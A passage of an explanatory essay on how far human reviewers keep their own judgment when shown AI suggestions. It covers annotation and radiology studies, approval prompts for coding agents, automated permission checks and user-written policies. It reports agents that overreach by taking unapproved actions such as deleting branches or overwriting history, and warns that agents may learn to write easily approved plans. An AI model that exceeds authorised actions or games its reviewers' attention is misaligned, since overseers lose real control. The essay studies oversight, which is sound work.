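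People who had to type rejected fewer figures. They left more wrong figures in place, which is undercorrection, and they rejected fewer right ones, which the researchers call overcorrection. Accuracy hardly moved because these changes offset each other. Each person's score came from seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with right ones:

accuracy = (4/7)(1 − undercorrection) + (3/7)(1 − overcorrection).

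A three-point rise in undercorrection offset a four-point fall in overcorrection. Raw scores were slightly higher for typing, at 68% against 66%, but a regression controlling for personal characteristics and time showed no difference.

Laziness may not fully explain the drop in overcorrection, because someone who has to supply a better figure must look for one and may discover that the AI's figure was right. Whatever the cause, equally accurate answers can still differ in quality as training signals. A person who leaves a wrong figure in place trains the predictor on its own mistake, while one who replaces a right figure at least gives it an answer it did not produce.

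The balance also depends on how often the assistant is right. If 95% of its figures were right, reviewers' accuracy would depend almost entirely on overcorrection. A typing requirement could then raise accuracy while letting more of the assistant's errors through, and a company that measured only accuracy would consider this an improvement.

This result bears on the ranking of the five interfaces for the glassware invoice, in which an editable amount put less pressure on the bookkeeper to accept the assistant's answer than an approve/reject button did. These participants rejected more figures when they only had to mark them incorrect than when they also had to supply the right figure. The button may therefore preserve more disagreement, although it records less of what the bookkeeper knows. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge and correct the figures, so that rejecting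 a figure never creates extra work for the person judging it.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

The kind of error affected detection more than any experimental condition did. Participants caught about 82% of slips such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, and 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. They spent the same time on wrong figures as on right ones, a little under a minute, so a wrong figure did not generally make them look harder.

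Some people who missed the rule-based errors would probably have made the same mistakes on a blank form. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so nobody can calculate s from their results. The pattern still suggests which invoices are risky. A bookkeeper will probably notice €8,400 where the supplier billed €4,800, but is less likely to notice that a clause in the contract makes the supplier responsible for breakages.

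Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied people with more relevant knowledge. They call their 18 participants clinicians, although 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students and four had graduated. Each spent about eight hours marking medical terms in hospital notes and matching them to codes from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts.

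In one part of the study, some notes came with terms already marked and coded. The participants handled wrong codes fairly well, with the median participant leaving 17% of them unchanged. Probably almost nobody would have picked those codes unaided, so s was about 0.83. Participants were less careful about passages that should not have been marked at all, such as the word "sister". They kept 33% of these on average, so s was about 0.67. Labeling the program's confidence in a code as high or low made no noticeable difference.

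Where the program had marked nothing, participants with pre-filled notes also found fewer of the terms that needed a code (58%, compared with 74% for participants with blank notes). An unmarked passage works as a default answer of "nothing to record here", and s measured against that default was 0.78. For multi-word terms, which the program often missed, the figures were 31% and 64%, and s was 0.48.

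Only three participants worked without pre-filled notes in that part of the study, so the comparison between groups is unreliable. Comparing each person with their own earlier work is more reliable. The three found on average 4% more of these terms than in an earlier round, while those who now had pre-filled notes found 12% fewer. In an exit survey, everyone given pre-filled notes said the markings had made the remaining terms *easier* to find.

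The Danish taxpayers who left the line for charitable donations empty behaved much the same way. The effect is especially harmful for a predictor, because the terms it misses are the ones people most need to add.

A list of suggestions can have a similar effect even when no answer is pre-filled. In another part of the study, participants marked a term themselves and then saw ten suggested codes, with a search box for finding others. When Levy and colleagues secretly removed the right code from some lists, participants marked and coded the affected terms correctly 53% of the time, compared with 76% for groups given full lists or no lists. Participants seem to have learned which terms the program could usually handle, and they searched less often for those terms. Some chose a nearly correct code, such as the one for ultrasound in general when the note referred to an ultrasound of the heart.

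### Attitudes, pay and experience

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The offer did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most people could expect to miss it, so a larger one might work. It is also possible that participants were already trying and that the tables were difficult.

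The AI's first three figures were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but both halves judged the next seven about equally well. Planting three errors at the start of a session may not be enough to make an overseer more careful.

Participants' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Many had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. The sceptics left fewer wrong figures in place and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey, and they performed like those who favoured AI, so an employer who recruits in the ordinary way would probably get a fairly trusting group. However, the study did not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ in other ways that make them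 careful.

Skill did surprisingly little to keep the medical students and graduates from leaving wrong codes unchanged. One participant who had found fewer terms than average in the earlier round left 8% of the wrong codes unchanged, while another who had been more accurate than average left 58%.

Professional experience helped the radiologists in a 2023 *Radiology* study by Dratsch and colleagues. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

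| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 0.63 |

No radiologist rated the images without a suggestion, but the simple model allows an estimate of s. Suppose a radiologist would give the correct rating with probability r on her own. She is then correct with probability δ + (1 − δ)r when the suggestion is right and (1 − δ)r when it is wrong, a difference of δ. The figures are approximate because this assumes that the two groups of mammograms were equally hard, which may not be true. Even so, a few difficult images are unlikely to explain a fall of 37 points among the most experienced readers.

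These radiologists did worse with wrong suggestions than the medical students did. One likely reason is that a wrong code in a hospital note often looks wrong, while choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories takes judgment, so people can easily persuade themselves that a plausible rating is right.

### Studies that found little bias

Several teams have looked for this effect and concluded that it is small. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), nine specialists in medicine and education marked steps of reasoning in texts where university students explained a diagnosis of a patient's illness or a pupil's behaviour problems. Five of the specialists saw suggestions from a mediocre model and four never did. The team told those five to accept a suggestion only if it matched what they would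 have marked anyway, and they accepted a little over half of the suggestions.

Schulz and colleagues called the bias negligible. Pairs in which one specialist saw suggestions agreed about as often as pairs in which neither did, and the groups used each type of label about equally often. Suggestions also seemed to speed up the work. Compared with an earlier phase, the medical specialists became 35% faster with suggestions and 21% faster without them. In education, the gains were 20% and 11%.

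Yet the specialists who saw suggestions agreed with the model more than those who didn't. Before the team introduced suggestions, the two groups had agreed with it about equally. Afterwards the gap was around 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Since 1 − α measures disagreement relative to chance, dividing its value for the group with suggestions by its value for the other group gives a rough estimate of s, between 0.69 and 0.87. In medicine, a smaller gap remained in rounds when nobody saw suggestions, so an overseer who has recently worked with the model may not give a fully unaided answer even on a blank form.

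Both descriptions of the data are fair. Schulz and colleagues found no sign that suggestions made the annotations less consistent with those of other specialists. The concern for counterfactual oversight is different: whether the remaining errors lean towards the model. A specialist's annotations can move closer to the model's suggestions without any change in how often that specialist disagrees with another.

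Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, found that suggestions also helped people without special training. Twenty-one social science students labelled tweets by what each said about the government's pandemic measures. On tweets that experts had also labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time, while the two groups with suggestions were right 91% and 83% of the time.

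The suggestions for those tweets were right 97% and 94% of the time, because the model had learned from the same expert labels. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than any of the three groups, so high accuracy here doesn't show that a student was careful. If we round the 97% up to 100%, s for the more accurate group is about 0.31. That isn't alarming here, because nearly all of the lost disagreements were mistakes.

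The rest of the tweets give better evidence that the students were thinking. Students rejected many plainly wrong suggestions, such as the label "comment" for a tweet about a model's protective suit. From the first round to the second, acceptance stayed at about 73% in one group and 68% in the other, so the students did not become more trusting. The original model was right on about 68% of tweets it had not seen, so careful students would accept suggestions at roughly these rates. But an acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

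One student, however, spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost everything. The researchers excluded this student's answers, which was sensible for a study of label quality but removed a clear case of rubber-stamping. The student was one of seven in the group and would have added roughly 0.14 to its average δ. In counterfactual oversight, those answers would stay in the record unless somebody checked how long they took.

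*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), the newest of these studies, gave 18 volunteers clips that resembled surveillance footage. They marked where each event began and ended, named it and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer worked on five clips with a model's suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, and the variety of labels barely changed.

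The volunteers left only 24% of the suggested events unchanged. They relabelled 50% and changed the verdict on whether the event was normal 32% of the time, but they deleted none. They moved the start of a suggested event by 1.4 seconds on average and the end by 1.1 seconds, and with suggestions in view they agreed much more closely on where events ended. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been adjusting the model's structure instead of building their own. An edited answer can still be too close to the suggestion, as when a bookkeeper changes a suggested €4,800 to €4,320 but the right amount is €3,840.

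### From surviving judgment to lock-in

The estimates of s show how easily a wrong yes/no default would survive retraining under similar conditions. Replacing δ with 1 − s in the earlier condition for lock-in gives

p > 1 − 1/(2s).

At s = 0.5 or below, any unaided agreement at all is enough.

| Study | Task | s | A wrong yes/no default survives if unaided agreement exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms, less experienced radiologists | 0.40–0.44 | 0% |
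| Dratsch and colleagues | The same, very experienced radiologists | 0.63 | 21% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Choosing themes (rough individual estimate) | 0.5–0.6 | 0–17% |
| Berzak and colleagues | Tagging words | 0.51 | 2% |
| Berzak and colleagues | Analysing sentence structure | 0.61–0.69 | 18–28% |
| Schmarje and colleagues | Classifying mouse bone and plankton | 0.56–0.59 | 11–15% |
| Schmarje and colleagues | Classifying everyday objects and turkeys | 0.81–0.82 | 38–39% |
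| Levy and colleagues | Rejecting wrongly marked passages | 0.67 | 25% |
| Levy and colleagues | Correcting wrong medical codes | 0.83 | 40% |
| Schulz and colleagues | Marking steps of reasoning | 0.69–0.87 | 28–43% |

The thresholds apply each s to a single yes/no question, but most of the tasks offered more than two answers, which makes it even easier for a wrong default to survive.

Difficulty is a better guide to s than expertise or the interface, because people kept more of their own judgment where they could see for themselves that a suggestion was wrong. Experts differed widely. The radiologists had some of the lowest values and the specialists in reasoning some of the highest, with crowd workers and trained students mostly in between. Results also varied with the same kind of proposal, which left an s of 0.82 for turkeys and 0.56 for mouse bone. A designer who knows s for one type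 of invoice therefore can't assume that it holds for another, and should expect it to be lowest where a careful check is hardest.

Only the mammogram and hospital-note figures come from suggestions that researchers knew were wrong. The other figures mix right and wrong suggestions, so some of the disagreement lost when people saw a suggestion may have been mistaken. Berzak and colleagues' blind rankings suggest much of that disagreement was sound, at least where two programs disagreed.

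Where researchers reported times, people spent on average between a few seconds and about three minutes on each item. Christiano's overseer could take much longer, but most of these participants could also have taken longer than they did.

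## Tests of approving AI agents' actions

Programmers who work with coding agents see an approve/reject button many times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's own computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally stopped before running a command or changing a file and showed a permission prompt with the proposed action, which the user clicked to allow or refuse. The prompt works like the bookkeeper's "Send €4,800?", except that the user's answer takes effect at once.

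Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August, so refusals had fallen by more than half. Acceptance rates do not show how carefully users looked at the prompts. Users may have stopped reading them, the agent may have improved, or the two figures may cover different users.

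Many users had also set things up to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic notes that many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Those sessions produce no prompts to approve, so the 97% doesn't include them.

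Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some reports had both problems. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, so we can't tell from these counts how often review fails.

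### Why users reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands, so they are evidently willing to say no to the agent. The gap has several possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that plans deserve rejection more often. To write a plan, the agent has to interpret a request that the user may have worded vaguely, while many commands only run a test or list files. In the simple model, unaided agreement p would be lower for plans, and the acceptance offset δ could be the same for plans and commands.

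Another is that people can understand a plan, whereas a prompt shows the text of a command, which may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

Prompts also come in far greater numbers, often while the user is busy with something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. How closely participants checked requests depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

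Finally, a user who has approved an agent's plan may feel that they have already approved its commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving the commands quickly is then reasonable, as long as the agent follows the plan.

These explanations for the gap are untested, because none of this research compares a plan with a prompt for the same action. One experiment tests whether people refuse requests more often when the prompt includes more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In their main example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier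 invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which contains the raw invoice rows.

People approved 55% of the forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next step. They approved 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. They approved 24% with a fourth version, which presented the same facts as a short statement of the action's consequences, with links to the evidence. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each.

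The fourth version produced better results, but the median decision took 33 seconds, against 16 with the conventional prompt, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. The wording of a command probably accounts for some careless approvals, but people still approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests when the evidence was on the screen.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a much larger test before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

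The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the check allowed would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second review was most needed.

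If every tester would have refused after a careful look, p is zero and surviving judgment s is 0.14. But some commands may have been hard to recognise as dangerous. If only half the testers would have refused after a careful look, s would be 0.27. Both figures are lower than almost all the estimates from people labelling text and images.

Detection also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but unless the dangerous command was placed at random, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may instead have been those who clicked through prompts fastest. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because about five out of six testers missed the command even when it came early.

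The design limits what the 13.6% can show about ordinary users. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer working on a real project. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't distinguish people who never read prompts from people who read some. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The gap of 75 percentage points still doesn't look like an accident, but a different set of commands could have produced a smaller one.

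The comparison also needs to include how often the check wrongly blocks actions, because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. In the March article, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, so the check's high detection rate does not come from blocking everything.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The stakes in these sessions were real, but users had chosen their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions may also not be typical of the rest.

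### A check on what the user authorised

Claude Code's automated check is a working system similar to counterfactual oversight. Claude Code asks a language model, rather than the user, whether the user has authorised each action, and goes ahead if the answer is yes.

According to Anthropic, actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without the check. Most other actions go to a separate model, which makes a quick first pass with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first pass flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

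The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. This partly meets Dai's condition that a system's output must not influence the label, but the model still has to see the proposed action.

Christiano's predictor forecasts what the overseer would say, while the check works out what the user's messages permit. This difference matters a lot when users approve nearly everything, because a model that learned to forecast clicks on permission prompts could be right 97% of the time by always answering "allow". On the testers' dangerous commands, the same forecast would have been right 86% of the time and would have let every one of them run.

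In a position paper that reports no experiment, Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on such clicks could make the problem worse. If developers treat each approval as a success, an agent may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because tired users approve them.

The check also lacks Christiano's random consultations. It escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent may ask for permission after a single block. The user therefore mostly reviews actions the check has blocked, and the user's answers provide no evidence about the dangerous actions it allows.

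Anthropic had to look elsewhere for such actions, and collected 52 real cases of overeager agents, which pursued the user's goal by means the user had not approved. The March version of the check missed 17% of them, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The quick first pass alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

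In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. That mistake is troubling if the user rubber-stamped the earlier action, because a careless click then counts as evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

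The March article says the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement" for careful review where the stakes are high. The August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The results from the 1,053 testers don't contradict this advice, since most of them evidently weren't reviewing carefully.

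### When users write the rules

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

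One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
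|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10 | 54% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. The 20-point gap between the first and third groups was statistically significant, but the gap between the second and third was not after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned the first participants at random and later added more people to the third group only, but the result was similar without the added people.

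People mostly used the rules to put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then said yes when the assistant asked. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing that the task required, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

Yan can't say why this group approved so much. Perhaps people felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor sign of how much protection a design gives.

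Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle particular actions. In the group with rules, participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take. If the earlier answer is treated as the unaided one, s is 0.57. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, and all of them had since chosen "ask" over "never".

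### How rare the bad requests are

The share of bad requests that people refused varies greatly between these experiments:

| Test | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts during coding | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 76% |
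| Yan, user approves every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

Anthropic's testers saw the fewest bad requests and caught by far the smallest share of them. They also had a coding task to do, while participants in the other two experiments only had to supervise. The tests differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little, but people may well pay less attention when they rarely find a problem.

If so, a better predictor would make its overseers less careful. When the bill-paying assistant is wrong about one invoice in three, the bookkeeper has a reason to open the delivery note. When it is wrong about one in 1,000, she has almost none, and δ may rise just as mistakes become harder to find. (Planted errors would raise the rate artificially, and a later section considers them as a way of measuring attention.)

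### A model of a tiring reviewer

Asking about fewer actions might save people's attention for the ones that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this idea in a simulation without human reviewers, so its results follow from its assumptions and are not measurements.

In the simulation, a program gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, lets those below some threshold go ahead, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

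r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer still catches every dangerous action at the 25th review but only one in five from the 65th onwards. Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones get past the program, but sending too many tires the reviewer, who then misses more of them.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is sent |
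|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action is less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them. Turan says this result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, and that a study of real people would have to establish how quickly they do. The percentages also depend on the 125 actions, which Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled alone.

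Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later, which makes the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect look particularly doubtful. If real reviewers are like these testers, showing them fewer actions can improve detection by about 12 percentage points at most, and they would still miss most dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, people who answered ten prompts approved slightly more overreach than those who answered 18, though 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

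Christiano's scheme already involves people in very few decisions, so it should avoid most of the harm from overload. But Turan's model doesn't cover reviewers who stop checking because the suggested answer is nearly always right.

### Models in the overseer's place

A company that can't get careful judgments from people might ask a language model to review the pre-filled answers instead. Models don't get tired, and the block rate of Anthropic's check stayed flat regardless of session length, but models can still be swayed by default answers.

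Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes whose contents are hidden, and can pay to reveal them one cell at a time. In half of the games, the player is first offered a default basket and can accept it or play on.

People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% of the time when it was, so s was about 0.24. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did when it was not the default, but always chose it when it was, so their s was zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up with the default basket 89% to 91% of the time, much like people. Gemini always turned the default down at first, then usually picked the same basket anyway.

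Accepting the default was often sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes. When a default was offered, GPT-4o's average score rose from 163 points to 180, and people's rose from 161 to 175. But the models that always took the default did so whether or not it was the best basket. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, did not remove the effect.

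As of December 2026, these models are several generations old, and choosing a basket is a different task from overseeing an agent. The results are a reason to test a model before relying on it as an overseer, but they don't show that current models would accept a wrong figure of €4,800. Anthropic's check suggests that the instructions matter too. Its model starts by assuming that an action is unauthorised, so its default answer is to refuse.

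Even a model that was never swayed by a default answer would be only a second predictor of human judgment. It could share the first predictor's mistakes, like the two sets of language programs that Berzak and colleagues compared.

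## Trials of designs that ask for more judgment

A company that wants the bookkeeper's own judgment can redesign the form to leave the amount blank, hide the assistant's figure until she has answered, make her wait, or show her the evidence without a conclusion. Researchers have tried all of these, usually to help people make better decisions. But in counterfactual oversight, the predictor has to learn what the bookkeeper would have said on her own, so even an excellent final answer can be a poor label if the assistant's figure helped to produce it.

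### Requiring a decision

Active choice removes the default, so nobody can answer by doing nothing. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that had used active choice unintentionally. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) savings plan. Only 5% failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with legally required forms. The company then switched to a telephone system that left employees out of the plan unless they called.

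Three months after joining the company, 69% of the employees who had to decide were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call to enroll. If 69% is the unaided rate, surviving judgment (s) under the default "not enrolled" was 41/69, or 0.59. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so most of the employees whom the default kept out at three months had postponed the decision rather than rejected the plan.

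The study compared people hired in two different years, and the plan's rules also changed between them. Most of the changes made the plan more attractive to the later group, so the true effect may be larger. One change may have inflated the effect by hurrying some employees to join, because those who declined on the form believed they would have to wait until January. But this influence should have disappeared within a year, and the later group took 30 months to reach 69%.

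A reminder would probably not have worked as well. At another company, Carroll and colleagues looked at employees who were not in the plan and had received a survey about saving. Of the 123 who filled it in, and so had thought about the plan, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of the 1,380 who did not reply.

Their theoretical model also includes a default so unsuitable that everybody rejects it at once, which amounts to active choice. A form pre-filled with €0 might work this way, but relying on it is risky, because some Medicare members kept plans that fit them badly. An empty box that the bookkeeper must fill in before submitting the form is safer, and it yields an unaided answer as long as nothing else on the screen suggests one.

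### Wording that favours one option

Keller, Harlam and colleagues (2011), in *Enhanced active choice*, still required people to decide but spelled out what they would lose by choosing the option the designers did not want. They asked 55 employees of an educational institution to imagine a workplace flu vaccination programme. In the plain version, people ticked either "I will get a flu shot this Fall" or "I will not". In the enhanced version, anyone who refused also had to accept a higher risk of flu and turn down a saving of $50. In the plain version 62% agreed to the shot, compared with 75% in the enhanced version, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups.

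A second study asked 110 people whether they wanted a reminder to get the vaccine. When the choice was plain, 52% said yes, compared with 93% when the alternative read "I want to remind myself to get a flu shot". If we treat the favoured option as a default, s is about 0.15, because 7% turned it down instead of 48%. The decision was hypothetical and the groups were small, but the result shows that a form with no default can still suppress most disagreement.

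Keller and colleagues also ran two field trials with customers of a company that manages prescriptions. Enhanced active choice roughly doubled enrolment in automatic refills compared with an opt-in offer, from 15.7% to 32% by telephone and from 12.3% to 21.9% on a website. Neither trial included a plain active choice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the wording. On the website, 15.2% of the people who enrolled through the enhanced version later left, compared with 10.2% of those who had opted in. There was no clear difference by telephone.

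For the bookkeeper, the enhanced version might offer "Pay €4,800 and avoid a late fee" and "Withhold payment and risk a dispute". Nothing is pre-filled, but the wording still favours the assistant's answer. A designer could instead encourage caution, for example by making the bookkeeper accept responsibility for any overpayment when she approves. This would bias the recorded answers towards rejection by an unknown amount.

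### Prompts in medical records

Hospitals also use the term "active choice", but for a design closer to an approve/reject button. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) covers 11 primary care practices in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. At three of them, the software checked whether a patient was due for a flu vaccine and prompted a medical assistant to accept or cancel an order. Vaccination orders rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to the eight practices without the prompt.

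If the assistant accepted, the doctor received a prepared order to review and sign. The study therefore can't separate the effect of requiring the assistant to decide from the effect of giving the doctor a default.

Vaccination rates still declined over the working day at practices with the prompt. Across all practices and years, rates fell from about 44% in the early morning to 32% at 4 p.m. At the practices with the prompt, the 4 p.m. rate rose from 33% to 40% but remained well below the morning rate.

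Kim and colleagues followed the prompt for only one flu season, so they can't show whether its effect fades over the years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* tracked six newly introduced alerts of various kinds over time. Response peaked early and then dropped for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. For two others, response rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly. Six alerts are too few to settle the question, but they give little sign that people quickly stop responding.

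However, doctors reported alert fatigue from an earlier version of the vaccine prompt, which went to both them and medical assistants. Because of this, and because it was unclear who was supposed to respond, the health system sent later prompts only to the assistants.

A prompt may also fail to achieve its purpose. *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) found that a similar prompt increased orders for breast and colorectal cancer screening, but the share of patients who completed the tests within a year did not change significantly. The review *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes a trial in which prompts made no difference to how 82 cardiologists prescribed statins.

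### Answer first, suggestion second

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a quick decision so that people have to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

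One forcing design asked people for an answer, then showed them the AI's suggestion and let them revise their answer. Another showed the suggestion only to people who clicked to see it. The third displayed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before showing the suggestion. Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
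|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient identified, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient identified, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When only correct answers are counted, s was about 0.16 when people saw the suggestion at once and 0.55 with a forcing design. The forcing designs preserved much more judgment but still lost almost half of it. They did not improve overall accuracy, and the figures imply that people also relied slightly less on the AI's correct suggestions. The experiment found no detectable difference among the three forcing designs, so it does not show that answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds.

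These figures describe final answers. When people answer before seeing the suggestion, the designer also has their first answers, and a predictor can learn from those even if people later change their minds.

Showing suggestions on request also yields some unaided answers, from people who never click to see one. But people probably click more often on hard cases, so the predictor would get unaided answers mainly to easy ones.

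Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when professionals see an AI's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. An AI flagged the findings it considered likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers.

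Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them. The eight who answered before seeing the flags agreed with 65% in their final answers, and revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed.

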